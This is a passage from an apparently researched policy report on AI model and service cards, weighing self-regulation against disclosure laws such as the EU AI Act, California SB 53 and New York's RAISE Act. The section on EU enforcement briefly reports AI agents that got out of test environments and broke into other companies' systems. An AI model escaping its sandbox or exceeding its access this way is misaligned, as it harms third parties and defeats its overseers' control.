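They tested this card on 20 analysts who used machine-learning models at work but had no degree in machine learning, statistics or computer science. Eighteen found it easier to read and understand than the standard card, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. Four felt it gave them too much information or too many options.

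These answers probably make the interactive card look somewhat better than it is. Every analyst explored the standard card first and then watched a demonstration of the interactive one, so they already knew something about the model and had received some help. Crisan and colleagues also recorded only what people said about the cards, not how they used them, and an analyst can like and understand a card but still choose the wrong model. In Winecoff and Bogen's account of this study, a significant proportion of participants failed to identify the model's basic purpose.

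One of the experts did change a judgement in a way that would matter to a customer. The expert first thought that the model worked well for a particular group, but reconsidered after seeing how few examples the result was based on. To measure this effect directly, researchers could ask 200 analysts to choose between two models, one of which has a weakness that makes it unsuitable for the job. Half would get a card that reports only the average score, and the other half a card with results and sample sizes for each group. Comparing how many analysts in each half chose the suitable model would show whether the extra detail helped.

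Winecoff and Bogen report that practitioners often look at a document briefly and then arrange a meeting, and that designers often prefer to talk to the data scientists. This works inside one company, but a small business that rents a model from Amazon or OpenAI usually can't call the people who trained it, so anything missing or confusing in the card is likely to stay that way. System cards and service cards therefore have to be clearer than internal documents, although their writers know less about the readers.

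Published advice can fail even when a customer has direct contact with the provider, as it did with the Oregon sheriff's office that used Rekognition without a threshold. A provider should therefore check its customers' settings where it can, instead of assuming that they follow the advice.

Customers have more influence when they ask for information before they buy. The review found that client requests are one of the few things that lead companies to take documentation seriously. A hospital, for example, could refuse to consider a diagnostic service until the supplier provided error rates for patients like its own. Clinicians should help write the hospital's questions. When researchers developed a documentation format for health data, the machine-learning experts focused on what the dataset contained, while the healthcare experts wanted to know about the diagnoses and how the data had been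 collected.

### When managers decide

Two workplace studies in Winecoff and Bogen's review had very different outcomes. In one, documentation helped teams think together about a complicated concept like gender and make informed decisions about how to label it in their datasets. In the other, the people labelling data recognised that identity was complicated, but their organisation still sorted race into categories that could not overlap. The researchers in the second study concluded that business demands largely determined how the organisation documented its data.

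The difference matters to anyone who expects a card to stop a bad release. A card's author may know what is wrong but have no power to change the product or the launch date. Even someone with a good plan needs approval from a manager who has other priorities.

A company can give a card more force by building it into the release process. For example, an answer in a fixed format could automatically schedule a legal review or block a launch until someone has dealt with a problem. Winecoff and Bogen point out that fixed categories can oversimplify risks, trigger the wrong response, and miss problems nobody anticipated. A company that uses such rules should also let employees request a review for reasons not on the form.

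None of the experiments described here tested whether cards block releases. System cards from OpenAI and Anthropic show that test results influence safeguards and access, but the companies had those results before they published the cards. A provider could supply better evidence by recording, for each release decision, what the reviewers planned to do, what they then read and what they decided. The record would show whether drafts of the card regularly changed the plan. The provider could publish the totals without revealing anything about unreleased products.

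### Outside pressure and the courts

The evidence that outside pressure works comes mainly from audits. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii improved their software after *Gender Shades*, an outside audit, exposed its errors. With a card, the provider has to publish the damaging figures itself.

OpenAI's card for its classifier of child abuse images could help test whether publishing a problem leads a company to fix it. If OpenAI reports detection rates by race again for the next version, outsiders can see whether the gap for images tagged as Black has closed. Even then, it would be hard to prove that publication was the cause, because the company already knew about the problem and may have been working on it.

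Lawsuits could reveal more than interviews about who uses cards. A company that has to hand over its emails may have to show who read a warning, when, and what they did next. A provider might use a card to argue that the customer ignored clear instructions, while an injured person might use it to show that the provider knew about a weakness. The studies that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed looked at practitioners and published documents, so they don't show how often either happens. A lawsuit that quotes a card doesn't prove that the card protected anyone, since the harm has usually happened by then.

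Companies might write less candid cards if they fear lawsuits. Winecoff and Bogen consider it plausible that practitioners avoid writing down possible harms because outsiders might use the document against the company. They also found other reasons for silence. Some practitioners felt unqualified to predict how other people would use their model, and some worried that a list of known problems would give customers a false sense of security about everything else.

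### Starting from the reader's decision

In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that companies should decide who a disclosure is for and which decision it should inform before they decide what to publish. Wallace works at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops guidance for the industry, and Allison-Hope is a consultant there. Both spent decades on company reporting about subjects such as climate change and human rights.

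Different readers have different decisions to make. Investors decide where to put their money, governments make and enforce policy, and campaigners try to protect people's rights. A benchmark score may help a customer or researcher but is unlikely to mean much to an investor, so Allison-Hope and Wallace don't expect a single report to satisfy everyone. Their first example is Anthropic's threat reports, which describe real attempts to misuse its models and are meant to help governments, security teams and other developers stop similar attempts.

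They also borrow the idea of "material" information from financial reporting. Information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main readers. By this standard, the results for each demographic group are material to a bank that has to treat its customers fairly, and the name of the programming language is not.

The article gives no evidence that disclosures designed this way lead to better decisions, and its authors have an interest in the approach, since the Partnership on AI published draft recommendations for company disclosure earlier in 2026. But their definition of material information is easy to turn into an experiment. A provider could show one group of customers the full card and another group the card with one item removed, then compare their decisions. If an item never changes anyone's decision,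 it probably belongs in an appendix.

This test should not be the only one. A poor result for a small group might not affect most customers' decisions, particularly if few of their users belong to that group, but it would still matter a great deal to the group's members. Allison-Hope and Wallace partly deal with this by including civil society organisations among the readers, but someone whom a face-matching service has wrongly rejected may need a much simpler document that explains what the service does, how often it is wrong and where to complain.

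### Measuring harm to affected people

No study described here measured whether a card reduced harm to affected people. The experiments counted ethical remarks, edits, downloads and opinions. These are early steps towards safer use, and later steps can fail. An engineer may notice a problem but fail to persuade a manager, or a bank may read the relevant warning and still choose the wrong threshold.

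A provider of a hosted service could run the missing experiment because it already has many customers. It could randomly give half of them an improved card, with separate results for each group and clear advice on thresholds. The rest would keep the existing card during the trial, so nobody would lose information. Independent researchers could then compare how often the two sets of customers wrongly rejected or accepted people.

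Suppose that customers with the existing card wrongly reject 2% of genuine users and that the new card would lower this to 1.5%. Researchers would need about 11,000 login attempts by genuine users in each half of the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Large services process that many very quickly, but the number of customers is a more serious limit because logins at the same bank share cameras and settings. With only ten banks, differences between them could easily hide the effect of the card.

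The researchers would have to measure both wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances, since a bank could reduce wrongful rejections by lowering its threshold, which would let in more strangers. They should also report the results for each group.

Finding out who was wrongly rejected is the hardest part. The service's records show that a face did not match, but not whether the person was who they claimed to be. The bank would have to check a sample of failed logins another way, such as by seeing which users later proved their identity with a code. This would miss people who gave up, so the researchers would need to contact some of them too.

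## Weighing the case for self-regulation

A card helps customers only if the provider keeps publishing it and includes the unfavorable figures. Amazon published its first service cards voluntarily, and OpenAI chose to report that its classifier misses more abuse images tagged as Black. Supporters of self-regulation think companies have enough reasons of their own to keep making such disclosures, while critics think those reasons weaken when a disclosure becomes expensive or embarrassing.

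### Why it might work

A provider knows its system better than anyone else. It knows which tests it ran, which results surprised its engineers and what customers complain about. An official who writes a form for a whole industry has to guess at much of this. In its classifier card, for instance, OpenAI explains why precision in live use differs from precision on a test set, a topic the original model card template doesn't include.

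Companies can also change a voluntary format quickly. AWS added safety and controllability to its service cards within about two years of the first ones. If a government had made the 2018 template compulsory, language model providers might still be filling in a section on camera types and have no section on jailbreaks.

Business customers have some power to demand information, since they can refuse to buy without it. Withholding it can also hurt a company's reputation. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about a week after Fortune reported that it was missing, although Google had already promised one.

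Compulsory disclosure can also discourage testing. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of economic research, gives the example of a drug company that studies side effects less because it would have to publish whatever it found. A provider that controls what it publishes can look for problems more freely, but it can also withhold what it finds.

### Why silence should look bad

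In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that sellers will reveal the quality of their products without being forced to. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box of apples. Buyers can see the box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty. The seller realises this and states the true number.

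The argument works even if there is only one seller, because the pressure comes from suspicious buyers, not competitors. With several sellers, the argument is easiest to follow if you start with the best one and work down.

In a hypothetical market, five companies each sell one service, with qualities of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Customers know that these five qualities exist but not which service has which, and they pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If no company publishes a card, customers pay the average, 30, for each service. The company with the best service can get 50 by publishing a card, so it does. The average of the remaining four is 25, which gives the company with quality 40 a reason to publish, and the same reasoning then applies to the companies with qualities 30 and 20.

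| Services without a card | Price of a service without a card | What the best of them gets if a card is free | What it gets if a card costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | 50 | 44 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 25 | 40 | 34 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 30 | 24 |
| 10, 20 | 15 | 20 | 14 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 |

When publishing a card is free, every service except the worst gains by doing it. Customers can then work out the quality of the worst service even if it has no card. Economists call this "unraveling".

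When a card costs 6, the process stops at the fourth row. The service of quality 20 would get 14 after paying for a card but gets 15 without one. The two worst services therefore publish no card, and customers pay 15 for either, overpaying for the worse service and underpaying for the better one.

A second outcome is also stable when publishing a card costs 6. If customers believe that only the worst service would lack a card, they will pay just 10 for a service without one. The company with the service of quality 20 then does better by publishing, because it keeps 14 (20 minus the cost of 6) instead of 10. The same companies can therefore disclose more, at the same cost, when customers are more suspicious.

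### Whether cards meet the conditions

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind this result and call several of them strong. Four matter most for cards: customers can check the claims, they take notice of them, disclosure costs little, and quality can be ranked on a single scale.

Grossman limited the argument to claims that a buyer can check afterwards at no cost, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor who claims to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world" has disclosed nothing, because nobody can test the claim. Cards contain both kinds of claim. A customer with a few hundred labelled licences can roughly check AWS's figures for AnalyzeID, but can't check a statement that AWS uses rigorous methods. Some precise figures are also impractical for a customer to check. Confirming Rekognition's false match rate, for example, would take millions of comparisons.

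For qualities that are hard to check, Grossman suggested a warranty. Buyers can't easily judge how well a car is built, but they can see when it breaks down, so a seller with a good car can afford to promise free repairs. An AI provider could offer compensation if error rates exceed those on its card. But Grossman assumed that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the quality of the car. Errors in face matching also depend on the customer's cameras and threshold, so the provider and the customer would often disagree about who caused them.

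In the apple example, buyers also knew that the seller had counted the apples. But a customer who finds no error rate for older people in a card can't tell whether the provider ran the test and got a bad result or never ran it.

Many readers are not suspicious enough when information is left out. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which one player had private information and could choose whether to reveal it to another player. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the others were too trusting when they were told nothing, unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes.

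Suppose that cards are free for the five services, but half of the customers assume that any service without one is average, and so worth 30. The other half reason correctly. If the price settles midway between what the two groups would pay, the services of quality 10 and 20 can each get 22.5 without publishing a card, so even the better one has no reason to publish. In this example, trusting customers keep the same two services silent as a cost of 6 did.

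Producing a card can take 40 minutes if someone only has to describe an existing model, but it can take months if the provider has to collect test images for every group and pay a laboratory and lawyers. The time and money required are mostly the same whether a provider has ten customers or ten thousand, so they burden small companies most.

Cards meet the last condition least well. One transcription service may handle accents better and another background noise, and customers will disagree about which service is better. Hotz and Xiao (2006) showed in *Strategic Information Disclosure* that when products have several attributes and customers want different things, even a high-quality company may choose not to disclose its quality, although disclosure is free. According to Dranove and Jin, one reason is that disclosure makes products easier to compare, which forces companies to compete harder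 on price.

A card with 40 results and one important omission looks much better than no card. Customers can easily see when a provider has no card, but they will probably notice a missing result only if they know to look for it. The economic argument is therefore a better reason to expect companies to publish cards than to expect those cards to be complete.

### What the critics say

Critics object that a provider can publish only its best results, even without reporting a false figure. Suppose a service is right 90% of the time and the provider tests it on three separate sets of 100 cases. If it publishes only the best of the three results, it will report about 92.5% on average. Dranove and Jin describe the same problem with credit ratings, where companies that shop around can bias published ratings even if every agency is accurate.

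Defenders of self-regulation can reply that customers and rivals will run their own tests and expose inflated figures. That is plausible for face matching, which outsiders have tested cheaply, but less plausible for whether a model can help someone make a weapon, since few outsiders have the expertise or access to test that.

A second complaint is that nothing happens to a provider that leaves something out. Jessica Newman was making this point when she spoke to Dastin and Dave about depending on companies' goodwill. Defenders answer that customers will leave providers that omit information, and that existing laws can punish some false claims. But only seven of the 23 companies contacted for the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index submitted a report, which suggests that most did not expect to suffer much for not submitting one.

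Candid companies may also get worse publicity than secretive ones. Experts mostly praised OpenAI for publishing its classifier's racial gap, but customers may be less forgiving. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023), a study of the privacy labels in Apple's app store, cites research finding that demand for an app falls when its label discloses that it collects sensitive information. An honest developer can then lose users to one that collects the same data and denies it. This can't happen in Grossman's model, which rules out lying.

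The last major objection is that competition makes companies hurry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Some of the new pledges depend on what competitors do. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, and seven outside experts graded the companies for the index.

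A company that pledges to pause could lose its lead, but it gives up relatively little by publishing a card, so companies may keep publishing cards after they abandon more demanding promises. Rushing probably harms the tests more than the document, because a company with two weeks until launch can still write 200 pages but can't run a three-month trial.

The same index found that five companies, including xAI, had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. This is progress, but the timing makes it hard to credit self-regulation alone.

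### Restaurant hygiene grades

Restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, provide an unusually close test of the theory. Inspectors visit each restaurant unannounced twice a year. Since October 2011, the manager has chosen before each inspection whether the county will post a letter grade from A to D online. Participation is free, the inspector is independent, and the website marks restaurants that refuse as "not participating". Anyone can read the detailed results and work out the missing grade.

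If the theory held, almost every restaurant would agree to post its grade. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of about 65,000 inspections led to a posted grade. Of the restaurants that refused, 49% would have received an A, so customers who assumed the worst about them would have been wrong about half the time.

Restaurants with an A were more likely to accept than those with a B, as the theory predicts. But among the A restaurants, the cleanest accepted less often than the others. Bederson and colleagues think the best restaurants may refuse in order to show that they don't need to prove themselves. A well-known AI company might decline to publish a card for the same reason, so a missing card doesn't prove that a product is bad.

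AI providers can be more selective than these managers, who had to decide before they knew their grades. A provider usually sees its test results first. The restaurants also became more selective once they knew their grades. A research assistant visited 26 of them in one neighbourhood and found seven that displayed the grade card inside. All seven had an A, while six of the 14 that had agreed only to online posting had a B or C.

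Los Angeles County began grading restaurants on hygiene in January 1998, and many of its cities later required restaurants to display the grades. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen, that customers had begun to respond to hygiene, and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by 20% compared with the rest of California. The study became a standard example of successful disclosure, and nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades.

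The result on illness is now in serious doubt. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added laboratory-confirmed cases. It found that a huge salmonella outbreak, caused mainly by contaminated eggs, had hit Southern California a few years before the grades began. Much of the fall in illness came from the end of that outbreak. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by about 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

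Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test, applying the original method to the other Southern California counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998. A real effect of grading should have appeared only in Los Angeles. But the method showed a fall of about 27% in Los Angeles and about 24% in counties that had changed nothing.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion. They found that illness had fallen significantly in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but not compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That could explain some of the later decline, but not the decline before 1998. The salmonella rate in Los Angeles had already dropped from 25.2 per 100,000 people in 1994 to 20.0 in 1997.

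Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers, so there is still reason to think the grades changed how restaurants and diners behaved. It is unproven whether the grades prevented illness. Likewise, an improvement in an AI provider's published scores does not necessarily mean that fewer people are being harmed.

How officials present the information also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%. A prominent alert on the lowest-scoring restaurants reduced it by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get another. The nearest equivalent for a service card would be a warning on the screen where a customer sets the threshold.

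### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1989 American chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care to repair their reputation. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so one company's mistakes hurt the reputation of more careful companies too.

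Every member of the industry's trade association had to adopt ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required "ongoing reduction" of waste but didn't say by how much. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nobody outside the company had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it, and the association had expelled no one for falling short.

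King and Lenox tested whether self-regulation worked in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They used the emissions that American factories must report to the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of production.

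Companies that joined the programme were dirtier than others in the same line of business, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's total emissions, weighted by how dangerous they were, fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report substantial progress while falling behind companies outside the programme.

The evidence that membership slowed companies' improvement is weaker. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the effect was no longer statistically significant. That method can detect an effect only through companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The safest conclusion is that the programme did not make its members improve faster than other companies.

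King and Lenox think some companies joined for the protection of membership. If outsiders can't tell a good member from a bad one, a polluter gets the same badge as a clean company without doing the same work. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the harm from a failure often falls on the whole industry rather than the company responsible, so each company has less reason to make an effort.

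They contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that the political scientist Joseph Rees credited with greatly reducing the risk of accidents at American nuclear plants. The institute was backed by a government regulator. It twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. But the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less price competition, so the threat of punishment may not explain all of the difference.

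Responsible Care has since become stricter. The American Chemistry Council's *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry* states that companies must now have third-party audits. King and Lenox's results describe only the earlier version.

### App privacy labels

The privacy labels in app stores resemble AI cards more closely than anything in the chemical industry does. Since December 2020 Apple has required developers to state, in a short standard format, what data their apps collect and why. Developers fill in the labels themselves, and Apple says it has not verified them.

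Many developers took a long time to add privacy labels to their apps. *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (2022) tracked more than 1.6 million apps and found that 70.1% had labels nearly two years after Apple launched them. Most of the growth in labels came from new apps, and developers almost never changed existing labels. Of the apps with labels, 41.8% claimed to collect no data.

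*Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) checked the labels by running the apps and recording what they sent over the internet. Of 5,102 apps, 3,423 (67%) had labels that did not match their behaviour, usually because the labels left out data that the apps collected. The share for the whole store is probably lower, because the researchers concentrated on apps that used sensitive data or whose labels disagreed with their privacy policies.

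Google's version does not seem much better. *PrivPRISM* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 81% of nearly 5,000 Android apps misrepresented their data practices. But *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) reports that researchers have found that developers both overstate and understate their data collection. Developers have little reason to make their apps look worse, so some of the errors must be honest mistakes.

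Xiao and colleagues found that poor guidance from other companies is a likely source of mistakes. Apps often contain code from other firms, such as advertising and analytics companies, and the developer is responsible for declaring what that code collects. Of 18 guides that such firms had written to help developers fill in their labels, 14 were wrong, incomplete or vague. The analytics firm Flurry, for example, collected precise locations through 76 apps, but its guide didn't tell developers to declare this.

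A company that builds a product on someone else's AI model is in the same position. If the model's card is vague about a weakness, the company may unknowingly repeat the error in its own card. Punishing the company would not help much unless the model's provider also had to correct the model's card.

### What made the difference

| Scheme | Who judged performance | What a poor performer risked | Result |
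|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990–1996 | The companies | Gentle pressure from other members | Members improved no faster than non-members |
| Nuclear industry institute | The institute, with a regulator behind it | Inspection or shutdown | Lower accident risk, according to Rees |
| Los Angeles restaurant grades | County inspectors | A low grade on display | Higher scores and a response from diners; effect on illness disputed |
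| Maricopa restaurant grades | County inspectors | Little, since it could decline a grade | Grades posted after 58% of inspections |
| Apple privacy labels | The developers | Little, since Apple did not verify labels | 67% of tested apps had inaccurate labels |

The schemes that seem to have changed behaviour had independent judges and some consequences for poor performers. Maricopa had independent judges too, but let restaurants avoid the consequences. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, but they are consistent with King and Lenox's suggestion that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders".

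Outsiders can learn about some AI services quite easily by testing them. The ACLU tested Rekognition for $12.33, and a laboratory could buy access to a dozen face-matching services and test them on the same images every six months. This would work much like a restaurant inspection, as long as providers could not recognise the tester's account and treat it differently.

General-purpose models are harder to inspect. METR needed private material from Anthropic to learn that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Large AI developers are more like nuclear operators than restaurants, because there are few of them and inspectors need inside access. But they compete much harder with one another than nuclear operators did, which gives each more reason to cut corners.

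Researchers also lack the kind of data on AI that made the study of Responsible Care possible. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because the law required all large facilities to report their emissions in the same way. Nobody collects comparable figures on how often AI services wrongly reject or accuse people, so an industry programme for AI could fail for years before anyone could show it.

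Penalties can also come from outside government. Many American insurers refuse to pay for treatment at hospitals that lack a certificate from the hospital industry's own accrediting body. Banks could agree to buy face matching only from providers with independent test results for every demographic group. They would need to choose the testing laboratory themselves, or at least prevent the provider from choosing it. Dranove and Jin point out that bond issuers select and pay the agencies that rate them, which gives the agencies a reason to rate generously.

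However, customers will only punish suppliers for failures that hurt the customers themselves. A bank loses business when its system rejects genuine users, so it has a reason to demand lower error rates. A shop that scans faces for suspected thieves loses very little when it wrongly stops someone who has never been there before. That person has no contract with the system's supplier and buys nothing from it, so they can't take their business elsewhere.

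## Requiring disclosure by law and enforcing it

A law can make a provider disclose information that no customer has asked for. It can also punish false statements and protect people who have no contract with the provider, such as a shopper whom a face recognition system wrongly flags as a thief. Since 2024, the European Union, several American states and a US health agency have adopted rules that require some kind of AI documentation. The health agency later decided to repeal its rule.

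The effect of a disclosure law depends largely on who receives the information. Anyone can read and criticise a public document. A provider can include trade secrets and embarrassing results in a file for a regulator, but outsiders then depend on the regulator to read it and act. Documents for customers reach the people who choose and configure a system, but not journalists, researchers or the people it affects.

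| Rule | Who must disclose | What the public gets | What others get | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Summary of training data | Technical file for regulators on request; shorter file for customers | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
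| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Report on each new model; safety framework from the biggest companies | Incident reports for the state | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI | Summary of training data | Nothing | None of its own | In force since January 2026, despite a legal challenge |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Report on each new model; safety framework from the biggest companies | Registration and incident reports for the state | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
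| US health software rule (HTI-1) | Makers of certified patient-record software | Summary of risk management | 31 facts about each predictive tool, for the software's users | Loss of certification | Repeal takes effect 28 December 2026 |

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has to prepare three documents and a policy for complying with copyright law. The longest is a technical file for regulators. Annex XI lists its minimum contents, including the model's architecture, size, training methods, data and energy use, and the methods and results of the provider's tests. The provider hands the file over only if the Commission's AI Office or a national authority asks for it, so the public never sees it and the regulator may not either.

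The second document is for customers who build the model into their own products. Annex XII requires it to cover matters such as acceptable uses, input and output formats, the licence and the type of training data, but does not list test results. The Act also requires the document to give customers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, which would be hard to do without test results. But no line in Annex XII entitles an insurer, for example, to error rates for Finnish claims.

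Only the third document, a summary of the training data, has to be public. A provider could therefore comply with Article 53 without publishing a model card. Providers that release a model openly do not have to produce the first two documents unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. It includes a Model Documentation Form that combines the two annexes and marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or customers. Companies that sign the transparency chapter promise to keep old versions of the form for ten years and normally to answer customers' requests for more information within 14 days. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security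 chapter.

The duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, while older ones have until August 2027. The Commission could not impose fines for the first year, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine companies, inspect models and restrict their sale, as The Next Web reported that month. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month. The investigations would concern AI agents that got out of test environments and broke into other companies' systems, rather than missing documents, but investigators would still have good reason to ask for the technical files.

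### Training-data summaries in practice

The public summaries are the only part of Article 53 that outsiders can check. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), which also assessed Amazon's summary for Nova 2 Lite, surveyed them in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published five days after enforcement began. The lab found 39 summaries, graded 38 of them and judged that another 20 models should have had one. If each summary covered one model, about two-thirds of the models that needed a summary had one (39 ÷ 59 = 66%).

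Most of the summaries got a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Many providers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't say which edition. Common Crawl publishes new editions regularly, so a newspaper can't tell from the name alone whether its articles were in the data. Under the official template, providers are supposed to list the websites their own crawlers visited, but none did. Some, including Mistral, also left out the crawler's name, which a website owner needs in order to block the crawler.

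The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with its model documentation, and the lab found the Google, Anthropic and Mistral summaries partly by accident. Google covered whole families of models in one document. Anthropic and Mistral wrote separate summaries for models in the same family, and these often showed important differences that a shared document would have hidden.

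The grades depend on the lab's own reading of the Act and the Commission's guidance, which neither a court nor the Commission has to accept. The count of missing summaries is also open to argument. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. AIAL counts this as a gap but accepts that OpenAI might not need a second summary if Sol is a version of Luna. The shortage of summaries from Chinese companies is harder to dispute. The lab found a summary from only one of them, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba and others had recently released models.

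California's AB 2013 similarly requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering twelve items, including whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material. The law sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement would have to rely on other laws, such as California's general ban on unfair business practices.

*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) criticizes the early disclosures. OpenAI's disclosure lists public internet sources, licensed data, synthetic data and material from users and human labellers. This is little more than a list of the places any developer might get data, and a copyright owner can't tell from it whether OpenAI used a particular book. Copyright lawsuits give developers a strong reason to be vague. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and to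 speak against its will. A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing.

Orr argues that even a detailed list of what a developer collected would not bring much accountability, because it would not show why the developer collected it. That is true for someone who wants to challenge how a developer filtered or labelled its data, but a website owner who wants to block a crawler only needs to know its name.

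### California and New York

California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring a system card. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish basic facts about each new model when they release it, including its intended uses, any restrictions and the languages it supports. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside testers were involved. The law accepts a system card or model card that contains this information, so the cards that OpenAI and Anthropic once published voluntarily now also fulfil a legal duty.

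SB 53 requires the report to appear no later than the model. This settles an argument from 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its card. The law also sets a numerical computing threshold for "frontier", a vague word that OpenAI used to explain why GPT-4.1 had no card. However, outsiders often can't check whether a model meets the threshold, because most companies disclose little about their computing resources.

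SB 53 requires developers to disclose little that is useful to a customer. A developer could comply without publishing any error rates and could leave most of the nine sections of the original model card template blank.

The biggest developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, which turns some voluntary promises into enforceable ones. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework appeared to require. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. If that defence works, a company can protect itself by wording its promises vaguely.

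New York's RAISE Act uses the same computing and revenue limits. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that every developer above the computing limit will have to publish reports on its models and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California generally allows 15 days. Companies above the revenue limit must also publish a safety framework and register with the state by 1 January 2027.

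New York seems better prepared to enforce its law than many regulators are at the start. It has set up an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the scheme, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November. The fines are small for companies of this size. They reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to €15 million, and could fine a company with annual revenue of €50 billion up to €1.5 billion.

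Both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, for good reason: a detailed account of how someone stole a model could help others steal one. But a customer may never learn that the model behind its product was involved in an incident. California will publish only anonymous yearly summaries, starting in 2027.

Illinois has passed a law that takes effect in 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares it with the other two laws and finds that all three focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

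The California and New York laws deal mainly with catastrophes. In New York, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Neither law would have required AWS to write a service card for Rekognition, or to report that a bank's system had locked out thousands of genuine customers. The EU's separate rules for high-risk systems come closer, because Article 13 of the AI Act requires instructions that state a system's accuracy and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups.

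### Federal policy and the White House accord

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws without replacing them with its own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure meant to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so state laws stay in force unless a court or Congress overrides them. Congress had passed no general rules for private AI systems as of 4 November 2026, according to *紐約AI監管開第一槍！* (張, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the New York law.

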